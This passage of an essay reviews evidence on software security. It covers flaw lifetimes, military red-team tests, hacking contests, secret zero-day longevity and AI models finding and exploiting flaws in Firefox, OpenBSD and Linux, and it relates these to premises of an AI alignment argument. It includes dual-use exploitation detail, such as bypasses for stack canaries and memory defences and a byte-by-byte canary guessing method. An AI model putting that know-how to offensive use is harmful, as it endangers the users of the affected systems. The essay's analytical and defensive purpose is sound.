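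They attribute the quiet period after a release to the time attackers need to learn a new system. Releases that reused more old code had shorter quiet periods. Programmers often assume that old code is safer because it has survived so long, but attackers have also had longer to study it.

A low number of vulnerability reports in the first months after release is therefore weak evidence that a product is secure. We should also expect few reports about a flawed product that nobody yet knows how to attack. This matters for any comparison with AI, because developers release new models often and each one has a short history.

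### How long flaws live

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) is the largest of these lifetime studies. The researchers linked 5,914 CVE records to the changes that fixed them in 11 open-source projects written mainly in C or C++. For most flaws, nobody had recorded when the faulty code was added, so they estimated the date from the age of the lines around each fix. They tested the method on 1,171 flaws with known dates and found that it overestimated lifetimes by 117 days on average. Individual estimates were often wrong by years, but the errors largely cancelled out in large groups of flaws.

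The average flaw lived for 1,501 days, or just over four years, and the median was 1,078 days. Projects differed a great deal:

| Project | What it is | Mean lifetime of a flaw (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium | the browser code behind Chrome | 758 |
| Firefox | browser | 1,339 |
| Linux | operating system core | 1,733 |
| OpenSSL | encryption library | 2,602 |
| Tcpdump | network monitoring tool | 3,169 |

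The average age of the flaws that developers fixed in a given year also rose, by about 43 days a year. Alexopoulos and colleagues suggest that programmers are adding flaws about as fast as they fix them, or faster, while the code as a whole gets older. They think this more likely than the hopeful explanation, that programmers now introduce fewer flaws than they fix, leaving mostly old ones to find. If that were so, the share of young flaws among those fixed should shrink, but they found that the distribution of ages kept the same basic shape while stretching towards greater ages.

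One encouraging sign was that flawed code was younger on average than the rest, and the gap was widening in some projects, including Chromium. Some of the oldest code may have run out of flaws that people can find.

Better tools made less difference to lifetimes than one might expect. Fuzzing, which tests a program with automatically generated inputs to see what breaks, became common in open-source projects around 2016. Fuzzers are especially good at finding memory errors, yet the lifetimes of memory flaws in Linux followed the same trend as those of other flaws. Even so, one fuzzer had led to fixes for more than 3,000 Linux bugs. Most of these never received a CVE number, in some cases because developers fixed them before the next release. A study based on CVE records leaves out flaws fixed that early.

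A newer study, *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* (2023), covered 3,663 flaws and found that half stayed unfixed for more than a year. This is compatible with the three-year median, since "more than a year" is a lower bound and the mix of projects is different.

### Estimating what is left in a million lines

These studies allow a rough estimate of how many flaws remain in a program. One example is a hypothetical program of one million lines, with nobody adding any code.

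The first OpenBSD version in *Milk or Wine* had 87 reported flaws in 10.14 million lines of code, or 8.6 per million. If those were 67.6% of the total, it began with about 13 per million. A mean lifetime of 1,501 days implies that people find about 22% of the surviving flaws each year (1 − e^(−365/1501)), leaving 78%. At that rate, about 4 flaws per million lines would remain after five years (13 × 0.78⁵).

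Other reasonable inputs give very different answers. The code that OpenBSD's developers added in the next version had 33 reported flaws per million lines. Ozment and Schechter also cite an estimate that well-written code has three to six defects of all kinds per thousand lines. If we take the top of that range and Anderson's supposition that 1% of bugs matter for security, we get 60 security flaws per million lines. The mean lifetime of flaws in tcpdump implies a yearly discovery rate of 11%, and the mean lifetime in Chromium implies 38%.

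| Flaws at release | Left after 5 years if people find 11% a year | 22% a year | 38% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 33 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| 60 | 34 | 17 | 5 |

Doubling the flaw density doubles the estimated number of flaws. The discovery rate matters more as time passes because its effect compounds. After ten years, the program that started with 13 flaws would still have about 4 at the lowest discovery rate, but at the highest rate the chance that any remained would be only about one in nine.

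An attacker who needs only one flaw cares less about the average than about whether the program has any. If flaws survive independently of one another, the most favourable combination in the table gives a 29% chance that none is left after five years, while 13 flaws and a removal rate of 22% a year give about 1%. Real programs also keep changing. OpenBSD's developers altered or added about 11 million lines during the study, more than the system contained at the start.

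The estimate also relies on lifetimes that researchers calculate only from vulnerabilities somebody eventually found. If some vulnerabilities are much harder to find than others, the estimated discovery rates are too high. AI systems have recently found old flaws in code that people had already searched heavily, which suggests that some are much harder to find. If the program also contained ten flaws that no existing method could find, every number in the table should be ten higher, but the published record would look the same until someone invented a method that could find them.

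### Does a bad history mean a bad product?

Steven Christey, who worked at MITRE, which runs the CVE list, argued about this with another security expert on a mailing list in 2006. In *On product vulnerability history and vulnerability complexity*, Christey (2006) wrote that a long history of bugs doesn't show how secure a product is now compared with others. He preferred to ask who had audited the product, how thoroughly, and how complex the latest flaws were. His example was the mail program Sendmail, which was notorious for its holes but whose recent ones were complicated and far from obvious.

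Crispin Cowan (2006), in a reply under the same title, said that past performance was one of the best predictors available. He thought a product's security changes only when something outside disturbs it, such as a new maintainer or a developer who learns about security, and even then it changes gradually.

The long-run studies partly support both Christey and Cowan. OpenBSD's original code did improve, as Christey would expect, but it took years, and old code still accounted for most of the reported flaws. Cowan's point is enough to support the first premise of the argument about alignment, that nearly every complex program has flaws. The flaws in these studies also survived years of everyday use, which supports the second premise, that ordinary testing misses many of them.

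A count of reported flaws can't answer Christey's questions. Ten reported flaws might mean that a product has few flaws and experts have searched it thoroughly, or that it has many and hardly anyone has looked. We have to tell these cases apart to judge the third premise, that skilled people who search usually succeed.

Schechter had earlier proposed using prices to do this. If people could buy and sell reports of unknown flaws in a product, the price would roughly reflect the labour needed to find one. A product whose flaws cost a million dollars each would be harder to break than one whose flaws cost a thousand, regardless of how many flaws had been recorded in each. Elspood's guess about million-dollar bounties also uses price to measure security, and testing it requires knowing what happened when capable people had a good reason to attack.

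## What happens when skilled people attack a system

Skilled people attack software in military tests, at contests with cash prizes, and on behalf of governments and criminals. The results bear on two claims that people often confuse. The first is that a determined attacker usually gets in, and the second is that getting in has become no harder over the years. The first could be true and the second false if attackers still succeed but need far more time and money than before.

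### Tests of American weapon systems

The US Department of Defense has red teams attack its weapon systems to find weaknesses before troops rely on them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, read a selection of test reports from 2012 to 2017. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), the testers found mission-critical vulnerabilities in nearly all the systems under development. For security reasons, GAO doesn't name the systems or say how many it looked at.

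The testers tried to take full or partial control of a system, and this often took little effort. In one case, two people got initial access within an hour and full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several systems contained commercial or open-source software that still had its default passwords, which the testers looked up online. One team made a message appear on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

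The defenders were also slow to notice attacks. One team worked undetected for several weeks. When another team rebooted a system to put it out of action, the operators didn't suspect an attack because the system often crashed.

Some officials responsible for the weapons told GAO that the tests were unrealistic because testers got more information and access than an enemy would have. Test organisations and the National Security Agency replied that a real enemy doesn't face the testers' limits on time and money. Most tests lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. The officials' complaint is partly valid for attacks that relied on inside information, but an enemy could look up a default password without any.

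GAO's findings are strong evidence that attackers can get into systems whose makers neglected security, but much weaker evidence about makers who try hard, which is the case that matters for premise 3 of the alignment argument. The department had only recently made the security of weapons a priority, and one programme had corrected just 1 of the 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment. At least one system kept out remote attackers, but not insiders or people with physical access to the equipment.

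The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the department's weapons-testing office, rates 6 of 12 systems as survivable, compared with 40 of 132 (30%) over the previous nine years. The improvement may be chance, since a true rate of 30% would still produce six or more out of twelve about one year in eight. "Survivable" also covers threats such as physical attack and chemical weapons, although DOT&E blames the 2025 failures mainly on cyber vulnerabilities. GAO (2026) reports that staff cuts since May 2025 have limited how closely DOT&E can oversee testing, so better scores in future could partly reflect weaker scrutiny.

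### Pwn2Own

Commercial software gets a harder test at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest run by the Zero Day Initiative. The organisers publish a list of products and prizes, and teams choose which products to attack. To win the full prize, a team must demonstrate a working attack that uses a flaw the maker doesn't know about. The maker then has 90 days to release a patch before the organisers publish the details.

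The Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 hacking contest paid $1,298,250 for 47 zero-days over three days in May (Childs, 2026). On the first day, when the targets included AI coding tools and Nvidia products, Childs counted 22 entries and 24 zero-days. The 2025 contest paid $1,078,750 for 29 zero-days (securitypointbreak, 2026).

Several teams broke into Windows 11, each using a different flaw, which fits the assumption behind Anderson's arithmetic. If they had all used the same flaw, a single patch would have stopped them all.

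The average payment per flaw fell from about $37,000 to about $28,000, but this doesn't show that software became easier to break. The organisers set the prizes in advance, and the amounts vary widely by target. thenote.app's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) lists $7,500 for an attack on Windows 11 and $20,000 for one on OpenAI's coding assistant Codex.

Citing the news site SecurityWeek, anintent (2026) mentions eight failed attacks, including one on Apple's Safari browser and a second attempt on Microsoft's SharePoint. A failed attack at the contest doesn't prove that the product is secure. One team failed to break VMware's ESX on the last day, but CyberInsider's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 concludes with $1.29 million paid for 47 zero-days* (2026) reports that another attack on it succeeded the same day.

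Nobody claimed the largest prize, $250,000 according to anintent, for an attack on Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for running several virtual computers on one machine. The attacker would have had to break out of a virtual computer and take over the real one running it.

### How long a secret exploit lasts

Contest entries become public, but many exploits stay secret. In 2017 the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, published a study of a private collection of more than 200 vulnerabilities from 2002 to 2016, using data from an anonymous research group. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reports that some of the group's members had worked for governments and that its exploits covered products from Microsoft, Google, Adobe and others. Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017)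 reports that 40% of the vulnerabilities were still unknown to the public, while Motherboard reports more than half.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), a RAND study, found that vulnerabilities stayed undiscovered and undisclosed to the public for an average of 6.9 years (their longevity). Other people independently discovered and disclosed 5.7% of them a year (the collision rate). A spy agency with 100 secret vulnerabilities should therefore expect outsiders to find and publish about six of them in the next year.

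A quarter of the exploits lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. The Intercept (2017) reports that severe flaws didn't have shorter lifespans than minor ones, and neither did flaws in more widely available programs. The 6.9-year average isn't comparable with the four-year average in the study by Alexopoulos and colleagues, because they started counting when a programmer wrote the faulty code, while RAND started when the private group found the flaw.

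Rediscovery can't explain all the early losses. At 5.7% a year, outsiders would find only about 8% of the flaws in 18 months (1 − 0.943^1.5), but a quarter of the exploits were lost by then. The Intercept mentions that software upgrades made some of them obsolete. So programmers may have destroyed many exploits while changing the code for other reasons.

In Rescorla's example, publishing a flaw was worthwhile only if the chance of rediscovery was above 80%. At RAND's rate, the chance would take about 27 years to reach 80%. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* likewise says the figures suggest fairly small benefits from prompt disclosure, if government agencies have had the same experience. It warns that the dataset is small and possibly unusual. RAND measured how often flaws became public, but critics of secrecy mainly worry that foreign agencies will find the same flaws and keep them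 secret.

Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris published a higher estimate of rediscovery the same year. They used records of flaws that people had reported to software makers, which probably explains much of the difference. People who hunt for bounties often search the same popular products with similar tools, so they tend to find the same flaws. Hard-to-find flaws may never appear in their reports. RAND's group kept its flaws secret, so its collection could include ones that nobody else was close to finding.

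The choice of interval can also significantly change the result, as Herr and Ablon (2017) warn in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*. RAND's rate was below 1% for the first 90 days. Neither estimate gives the chance that any two searchers will find the same flaw. For a defender, the higher figure is more relevant to flaws that bounty hunters can find, and the lower one to flaws that a well-funded attacker has kept secret.

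### Has getting in become harder?

Google's threat researchers also count the zero-days that attackers use, a narrower category than all exploited vulnerabilities. Here the attackers choose the targets, and the count is again a minimum. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, give these totals:

| Zero-days used in attacks | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
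| All products | 100 | 78 | 90 |
| Operating systems, including phones | 33 | 31 | 39 |
| Phones only | 17 | 9 | 15 |

Defenders may have made progress even though the totals have stayed between 60 and 100 for several years, because the totals count flaws rather than attacks. Several of the phone attacks that researchers uncovered in 2025 used three or more flaws in a row, because one was no longer enough to get past the phone's defences. If every attack used to need one flaw and now needs three, the count would triple with no increase in attacks. Researchers also recovered more complete chains of flaws in 2025 than before, which raised the count.

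Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the 2025 total, a record low. Charrier and colleagues think stronger browser defences are working, but they also say attackers have become better at hiding. The attacks that escaped from a browser's restricted compartment also suggest that the defences are working. None of the 2025 escapes the researchers examined relied on a general flaw in the compartment itself, and the attackers had to exploit the particular operating system or hardware underneath.

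Meanwhile, attackers have found easier targets. Business software and equipment accounted for 43 of the 90 zero-days, the most so far, and 21 of those were in security and networking products. Common causes included poor input checking and gaps in the rules about who may do what. So breaking into a company may be no harder than before, even if its employees' browsers are more secure.

Defences can improve without making a network much safer if attackers improve too. Edwards (2019), in *DoD's Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon's Cybersecurity Posture*, reports that red teams had more difficulty breaching the US Department of Defense's networks in fiscal 2018. However, DOT&E, the department's testing office, estimated that the improvements were not outpacing potential enemies' growing abilities.

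Later assessments are also mixed. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* covers 49 assessments in fiscal 2022 and says that even partial use of zero trust could help if well-trained people ran the defences. Zero trust means continually checking users and devices instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. But DOT&E found that relatively simple radio attacks caused critical disruption in fiscal 2023.

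Exploit prices are hard to interpret as a measure of difficulty, even though a seller has to cover the cost of the work. *RAND Zero Days Thousands of Nights* (blkstone, 2017) quotes two findings from the RAND study that show why. One research firm said it charged three to five times the prices on the public list of Zerodium, a company that buys exploits, so published prices may be far from what buyers pay. RAND also found that the buyer can often set the price regardless of how long the exploit took to find.

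A rise in the price of phone or browser exploits could therefore mean that there are more buyers or that they have more money. In 2025, for the first time, Google's researchers attributed more zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spying tools, than to traditional state espionage groups. They say these vendors have given a wider range of customers access to zero-days, which would tend to push prices up even if phones were no harder to attack. The longer exploit chains are better evidence of rising difficulty, because they show that attackers have to do more work.

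Breaking into browsers and phones has therefore probably become harder. The evidence of improvement is much weaker for business equipment and weapons.

### Would anything survive a million-dollar bounty?

Elspood guessed that hardly any program would last a year without someone claiming the bounty. This looks right for Windows 11. A team at Pwn2Own disclosed a previously unknown flaw in it for $7,500, so a bounty more than 130 times as large is very unlikely to go unclaimed for a year.

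But that depends on what the bounty is for. The $7,500 attack let someone who could already run programs on the computer gain more control over it. A bounty for taking over the computer remotely, without any help from its user, would be much harder to claim. Elspood's guess could be right for only the first kind of bounty, even for the same product.

Hyper-V is the nearest thing to a counterexample at the 2026 contest, but it is a weak one. The prize was a quarter of elspood's figure, and teams had to claim it at a three-day event. Someone with a working attack might have kept it to sell for more elsewhere. A bounty measures security only if it at least matches what a rival buyer would pay, and the price that RAND's firm reported suggests that public offers can fall well short of that.

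The guess is untested for most programs, because nobody has offered a million dollars to break them. Google's researchers found 20 vendors that each had just one exploited zero-day in 2025. Those vendors' products might be much more secure than Windows, or attackers might have less reason to study them.

### The attempts that leave no record

A team that spends six months on Hyper-V and finds nothing has no reason to enter Pwn2Own, so the contest's failures are mostly exploits that a team thought were good enough to bring. RAND's data has a similar gap because it comes from a collection of finished exploits. It shows that the group that wrote them took a median of 22 days to turn a vulnerability into a working exploit, but not how often the group searched a product and gave up.

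When many teams attack the same product, attackers can look far more reliable than they are. Suppose 20 skilled teams attack a product each year, and each independently has a 10% chance of success. On average, 18 of them fail. But the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, so the public sees someone break the product nearly every year.

The weapons tests suffer less from this problem because a red team reports its results whether or not it gets in, which is how GAO knew about the system that kept remote attackers out. But those tests mostly involved poorly defended systems, while the evidence about well-defended products comes from contests and private collections that leave out most failures. For popular commercial software, the evidence supports premise 3 if "skilled people usually succeed" means that somebody will succeed, but it doesn't show how often a particular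 team would.

The record also leaves out successes. At least 40% of the flaws in RAND's collection were still secret when the study came out. These hidden successes matter more than the hidden failures to someone deciding whether to trust a product, because each secret exploit is a way in that already exists, while a failed attempt only means that one team didn't find one.

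## What machine search for flaws has found since 2025

Researchers who use an AI system to search for flaws can log every attempt and its cost, including the failures that human searchers rarely report, and can cover far more code than a human team could read. Since 2025, several groups have run such searches on software that experts had reviewed for decades, which gives a better idea of how much the experts had missed.

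### A contest with planted flaws

From 2023 to 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems that use language models to find and patch flaws. The systems had to work without human help on real C and Java projects, according to *SoK* (2026), an academic analysis of the contest. For the final in August 2025, the organisers added 70 flaws to 54 million lines of code.

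Together the teams found 54 of the planted flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%), according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. Elsewhere DARPA gives 86% and 68%, which are the same 54 and 43 flaws as shares of a smaller total, the 63 challenges counted in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. With either total, the systems did far better than in the semifinal a year earlier, when they found 37% and patched 25%.

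The teams also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied patches for 11. If these had been as easy to find as the planted ones, the code would have contained only about 23 real flaws (18 ÷ 0.77). At the rate estimated from OpenBSD, about four per million lines after five years, it would have contained more than 200. So real flaws were probably much harder to find than planted ones, or the teams looked mainly where the organisers had planted something. Either way, the 77% is not a reliable estimate of the share of real flaws that such systems would catch.

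DARPA also advertises an average cost of about $152 per task. A "task" is any successful submission, such as a demonstrated flaw or a patch, and several teams could submit the same flaw. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models, which at $152 each comes to about 2,400 submissions. Not counting engineers' pay, they spent about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws, planted and real, which is still not much for a flaw in important software.

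After the final, DARPA offered each of the seven finalists up to $200,000 to find and fix flaws in critical software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they had found 83 flaws by March 2026.

### Flaws that survived decades of review

Google's Big Sleep is an agent, meaning an AI system that can take actions, such as running a program to test for a suspected flaw. The first 20 vulnerabilities it reported were mostly in open-source software, including the video library FFmpeg and the image editor ImageMagick, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google’s AI Agent ‘Big Sleep’ Flags 20 Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*.

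Google's *A summer of security* reports that Big Sleep found a critical flaw in the database software SQLite that only attackers had known about. Google says it fixed the flaw before they could use it. The rediscovery was not entirely independent, because intelligence from Google's threat researchers helped direct the search.

In early 2026 the Chrome team built a newer search system and found a flaw that had been in the browser for more than 13 years, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026). The flaw would have let an attacker who already controlled one compartment of the browser read files on the user's computer. Android Authority reports that Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 major versions combined.

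The best-known finds came from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for public release and gave about 50 organisations access, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026).

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's team used the model to search for flaws. The team asked it to find a vulnerability in a program and left it to work alone. Each copy focused on a different file, so that hundreds of copies would not all find the same flaw, and another copy then checked the reports.

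One flaw, which had been in OpenBSD for 27 years, let a remote attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answered ordinary internet connections. The team found it, along with several dozen other findings, by running the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total. The flaw is embarrassing for a project famous for its security, but the result is also fairly good, since this was the most serious finding and it allowed a crash, not a takeover.

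A flaw this old is what we'd expect if OpenBSD's original flaws are slowly being found and fixed. At the rate of discovery that Ozment and Schechter estimated, about two of them would still be there after 27 years.

The model also found a flaw in FFmpeg that reviewers and automated tests had missed for 16 years. Carlini and colleagues say the flaw would be hard to turn into a working attack.

The team's larger claim, that the model found thousands of serious flaws, is harder to check. At publication, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws, so the team kept nearly all the details secret. The team extrapolates to the rest from 198 reports that contractors reviewed by hand. The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of those cases. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, which makes the accounts of outside developers more valuable.

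### Mozilla's account of Firefox

Mozilla has published the most detailed account. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, searched Firefox for two weeks and found 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, which Anthropic says equals almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in all of 2025.

Mozilla then tried Mythos Preview. The Firefox 150 release in April fixed 271 vulnerabilities that the model had found, of which Mozilla rated 180 high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, the developers fixed 423 security bugs that month, compared with about 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Some of the bugs were 15 or 20 years old.

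Mozilla's engineers rate certain kinds of memory error "high severity" on the assumption that a sufficiently determined attacker could exploit any of them, usually without building an attack to check. The rating doesn't mean that the flaw is enough to take over a computer, since an attacker would normally need several flaws in a row to get out of the browser's compartments. Even so, the numbers strongly support premise 2 of the alignment argument, that ordinary testing misses many flaws, because Firefox had already been through decades of reviews and automated tests.

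In November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model trained for security work, and said it had found another 81 high-severity flaws in Firefox. Brian Grinstead, a senior Firefox engineer, said developers had already hardened the browser with several generations of AI models (Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed*, 2026).

### False reports and tired maintainers

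Some machine-written reports describe flaws that don't exist. Mozilla's engineers say that until a few months before their spring campaign, open-source projects knew AI-generated reports mostly as "unwanted slop". Anyone could produce a plausible report in minutes, and a maintainer had to spend hours disproving it. Even in March, Grinstead and his colleague Christian Holler called most AI-generated bug reports garbage, according to InfoQ (2026). They made an exception for Anthropic's, which included small test cases that reproduced each problem.

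Those test cases matter more than the model's prose. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because a standard tool can check whether they are real, and Mozilla confirmed all 112 bugs that Anthropic first sent. That record is little guide to flaws such as a mistaken rule about who may read a file, because no such automatic check exists for them. In OpenAI's search of Linux, GPT-6 Cyber flagged 2,308 potential flaws, and OpenAI reproduced 1,726 of them, about three quarters, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*.

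Accurate reports also take work to handle. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's campaign. By November the Firefox team was spending 27% of its engineering effort on security flaws, compared with about 10% a year earlier, according to 何 (2026), in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*. That month Mozilla also began requiring most outside contributors to get approval before submitting a fix. Root.cz's *Mozilla zpřísnila pravidla pro přispívání do Firefoxu* reports that Mozilla blamed the growing use of AI tools and the burden on reviewers. In *Patch the Planet* (2026), OpenAI concedes that many maintainers have to sort more reports in the same limited time, and offers to have security engineers check findings first.

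### From a flaw to a working attack

These models used to be much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Anthropic's team gave Opus 4.6 a set of Firefox flaws that Mozilla had since patched, and it produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, though these were repeated successes on the same set of flaws rather than 181 separate ways into Firefox.

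Breaking into an organisation takes many more steps. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, confirmed that Mythos Preview can carry out multi-stage attacks by itself. In the Institute's simulated 32-step network attack, the model finished 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. A later checkpoint (saved version) of the model finished 6 of 10.

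Ten attempts is a small sample, and two equally capable models could show a gap at least this large in the newer one's favour up to about 13% of the time. The gap between the versions' scores is also larger than the gap in their reliability on any single step. If all 32 steps were equally hard and the model got one try at each, finishing 30% of attempts would require about 96% reliability per step, and finishing 60% would require about 98%.

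OpenAI has since reported that its models, including GPT-6 Cyber, combined flaws to break out of virtual machines and run code on the computers hosting them. Nobody claimed the Hyper-V prize at Pwn2Own for this kind of attack, though OpenAI's targets may have been easier. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given flaw in a remote target, and that its predecessor scored 32.1%.

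### Are flaws sparse or dense?

Security researchers have long asked whether a program's flaws are sparse or dense. If they are sparse, each fix noticeably reduces the number left, and enough searching will eliminate them. If they are dense, people can fix flaws for years and leave almost as many as before. This matters for alignment because finding and correcting bad behaviours one at a time is a reasonable plan only if they eventually run out.

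Repeated sweeps with the same tool could settle the matter for a given program. Suppose each sweep finds a fixed share of the flaws that remain, developers fix those, and nobody adds new code. These two imaginary programs look identical after one sweep:

| | Flaws at the start | Share found per sweep | Sweep 1 | Sweep 2 | Sweep 3 | Sweep 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 400 | 60% | 240 | 96 | 38 | 15 |
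| Dense | 20,000 | 1.2% | 240 | 237 | 234 | 231 |

With two sweeps, we can estimate how many flaws a program had originally. If the first sweep finds a flaws and the second finds b, the estimated total is a² ÷ (a − b). For the sparse program, this gives 240² ÷ 144 = 400.

None of the published searches is this clean, because each new sweep of Firefox used a different model. Opus 4.6 found 14 high-severity flaws, Mythos Preview found 180 and GPT-6 Cyber found 81. The jump from 14 to 180 shows that finding few flaws is weak evidence that few exist. Someone who saw only the February result of 14 might have concluded that Firefox was nearly free of them.

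The fall from 180 to 81 looks more like depletion, but the formula gives an implausible answer. It implies about 327 high-severity flaws in total, with 66 left after both searches. Yet Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 108 high-severity flaws by itself, and OpenAI reported only 41 of them, according to Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi*. Other people reported the remaining 67, and Mozilla had been fixing more such flaws since April.

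Fixes have not clearly slowed either. Firefox 159 came out two weeks after the previous version and fixed 167 flaws of all severities, which is not obviously slower than 423 in a month. Such comparisons need care because Mozilla now publishes a separate CVE record for each memory flaw its own staff find, where it used to group them, as Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*. The figure of 423 counts individual bugs, so it avoids most of that problem. Programmers also keep adding code, so some of October's flaws may have been new.

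Linux provides a hint in the other direction. In November its creator, Linus Torvalds, repeated a claim that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, adding that this "sounds lovely if true". That would mean the backlog of reported flaws was shrinking, but not necessarily the supply of undiscovered ones. OpenAI built working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, and The Indian Express's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports that 588 were previously unknown. The other 360 would suggest a limited supply if the model rediscovered them by itself, but they wouldn't be evidence either way if OpenAI's researchers gave it those flaws to exploit.

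Mozilla says in *The zero-days are numbered* that "the defects are finite" and that developers can now hope to find them all. A finite number could still be twenty thousand, so finiteness alone is weak support for that hope. Mozilla's better argument is that people designed Firefox in parts that a person can reason about. Its engineers had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and no kind of flaw that such a researcher could find but Mythos Preview couldn't. If that is right, there is no further class of flaws that only future models could find. Two weeks later the same team wrote that there were still more flaws to find, and GPT-6 Cyber found 81 after that.

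Carlini and colleagues say that reviewers have already removed almost all the trivial bugs from heavily audited code, so the easy flaws seem to run out. But so far, each better searcher has found more flaws that earlier ones missed. To learn whether the flaws that current models can find are also running out, someone would have to run one model over one frozen version of a program until it stopped finding anything, then try the next model.

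### Which side gains

Anthropic's team expects defenders to win in the long run because defenders can search their own code before releasing it, while attackers have to wait until it is out. The precedent is fuzzing, which people once feared would mainly help attackers but which is now routine in defence. Mozilla plans to scan each change as programmers submit it. In Anderson's arithmetic, the attacker had the advantage because different people found different flaws. If everyone's tools find the same flaws, a defender who searches first leaves far fewer for attackers to find.

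That works only if somebody fixes the flaw and users install the fix. A published fix can also show attackers where the flaw was. Researchers at Epoch AI tested this risk with GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download. They gave it public information about recent changes to Firefox, and it built working attacks on six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack took 12 to 48 hours, and some trials cost about $1,000 in computing, according to Astera's *ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась находить и использовать уязвимости Firefox*.

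The researchers ran this in a prepared laboratory, but it suggests that owners have days, at most, to install an update safely. Many business systems take far longer to update. Thomas, in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*, reports that Mozilla has responded by trying not to expose fixes for different layers of the browser at the same time, so that an attacker who works out one flaw from its fix has fewer clues to the next. 何 reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned that the huge number of flaws AI tools are finding could cause more outages unless people deal with them properly.

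AI-written code could undo much of the progress. Mozilla's optimism depends on people being able to understand the software, and it warns in a footnote that code may become too complex for people to understand as AI writes more of it. Bugs might then become more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. Nobody in these accounts has measured whether that is happening.

Defenders have the advantage that they can redesign software to block a whole kind of attack without first finding every flaw. Some years ago, after researchers had escaped Firefox's compartments several times by the same general route, Mozilla changed the browser's design to close that route instead of fixing each case. When its engineers read the logs of the AI searches, they found many attempts to escape that way, all of which had failed. Similar design changes may work against most of the remaining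 flaws, since 97 of the 167 that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 159 were of one kind, in which a program keeps using memory it has already given up.

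## Natural experiments in removing whole classes of flaw

Every year elspood tested the same organisation's website and reported the same cross-site scripting flaw in the same form. The developers kept adding filters that recognised the latest attack, and the next year a slightly different attack got through. *Security Mindset* compares this to airport security, which makes passengers take off their shoes and hand over their liquids because of past plots.

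Suppose a shop's website prints each customer's name on a page. An attacker enters a "name" containing a script tag, which marks the text after it as a program for the browser to run. A filter can delete script tags, but browsers also run programs attached to images, links and buttons, and whoever writes the filter has to think of them all. Output encoding deals with the cause. Just before putting the name on the page, the site replaces every character that has a special meaning there, so that `<` becomes `&lt;`, and the browser displays the attacker's program as text instead of running it. The developer doesn't need to know what the attack looks like, but does need to know where the text is going, since a name inside a link needs different encoding from a name in a paragraph.

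### Making overflows harder to exploit

Google's security engineers write in *Secure by Design* (2024) that memory-safety flaws had their fiftieth anniversary in 2022. For much of that time programmers kept writing in C and its relative C++, and added defences that made the flaws harder to exploit. Any of these three would stop the sixteen-byte overflow in the CS 161 textbook:

| Defence | How it works | How attackers get round it |
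|---|---|---|
| Stack canary | The compiler puts a secret value between the buffer and the return address, and the program stops if the value has changed | They learn the value first, or change other data without touching it |
| Non-executable memory | The computer refuses to run instructions stored in areas meant for data | They string together pieces of code already in the program |
| Address randomisation | The operating system loads the program at a different location each time | They use a second flaw to learn one address, then work out others from it |

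A canary is hard to guess only if an attacker has to guess all of it at once. On many 64-bit systems it has seven random bytes, which gives 2⁵⁶ (about 7 × 10¹⁶) possibilities. But some servers handle each connection in a fresh copy of the same process, and every copy has the same canary, so an attacker can guess one byte at a time. They overwrite just the first byte and see whether that copy crashes. After at most 256 tries they know the byte and can start on the next, so the whole canary takes at most 7 × 256 = 1,792 tries.

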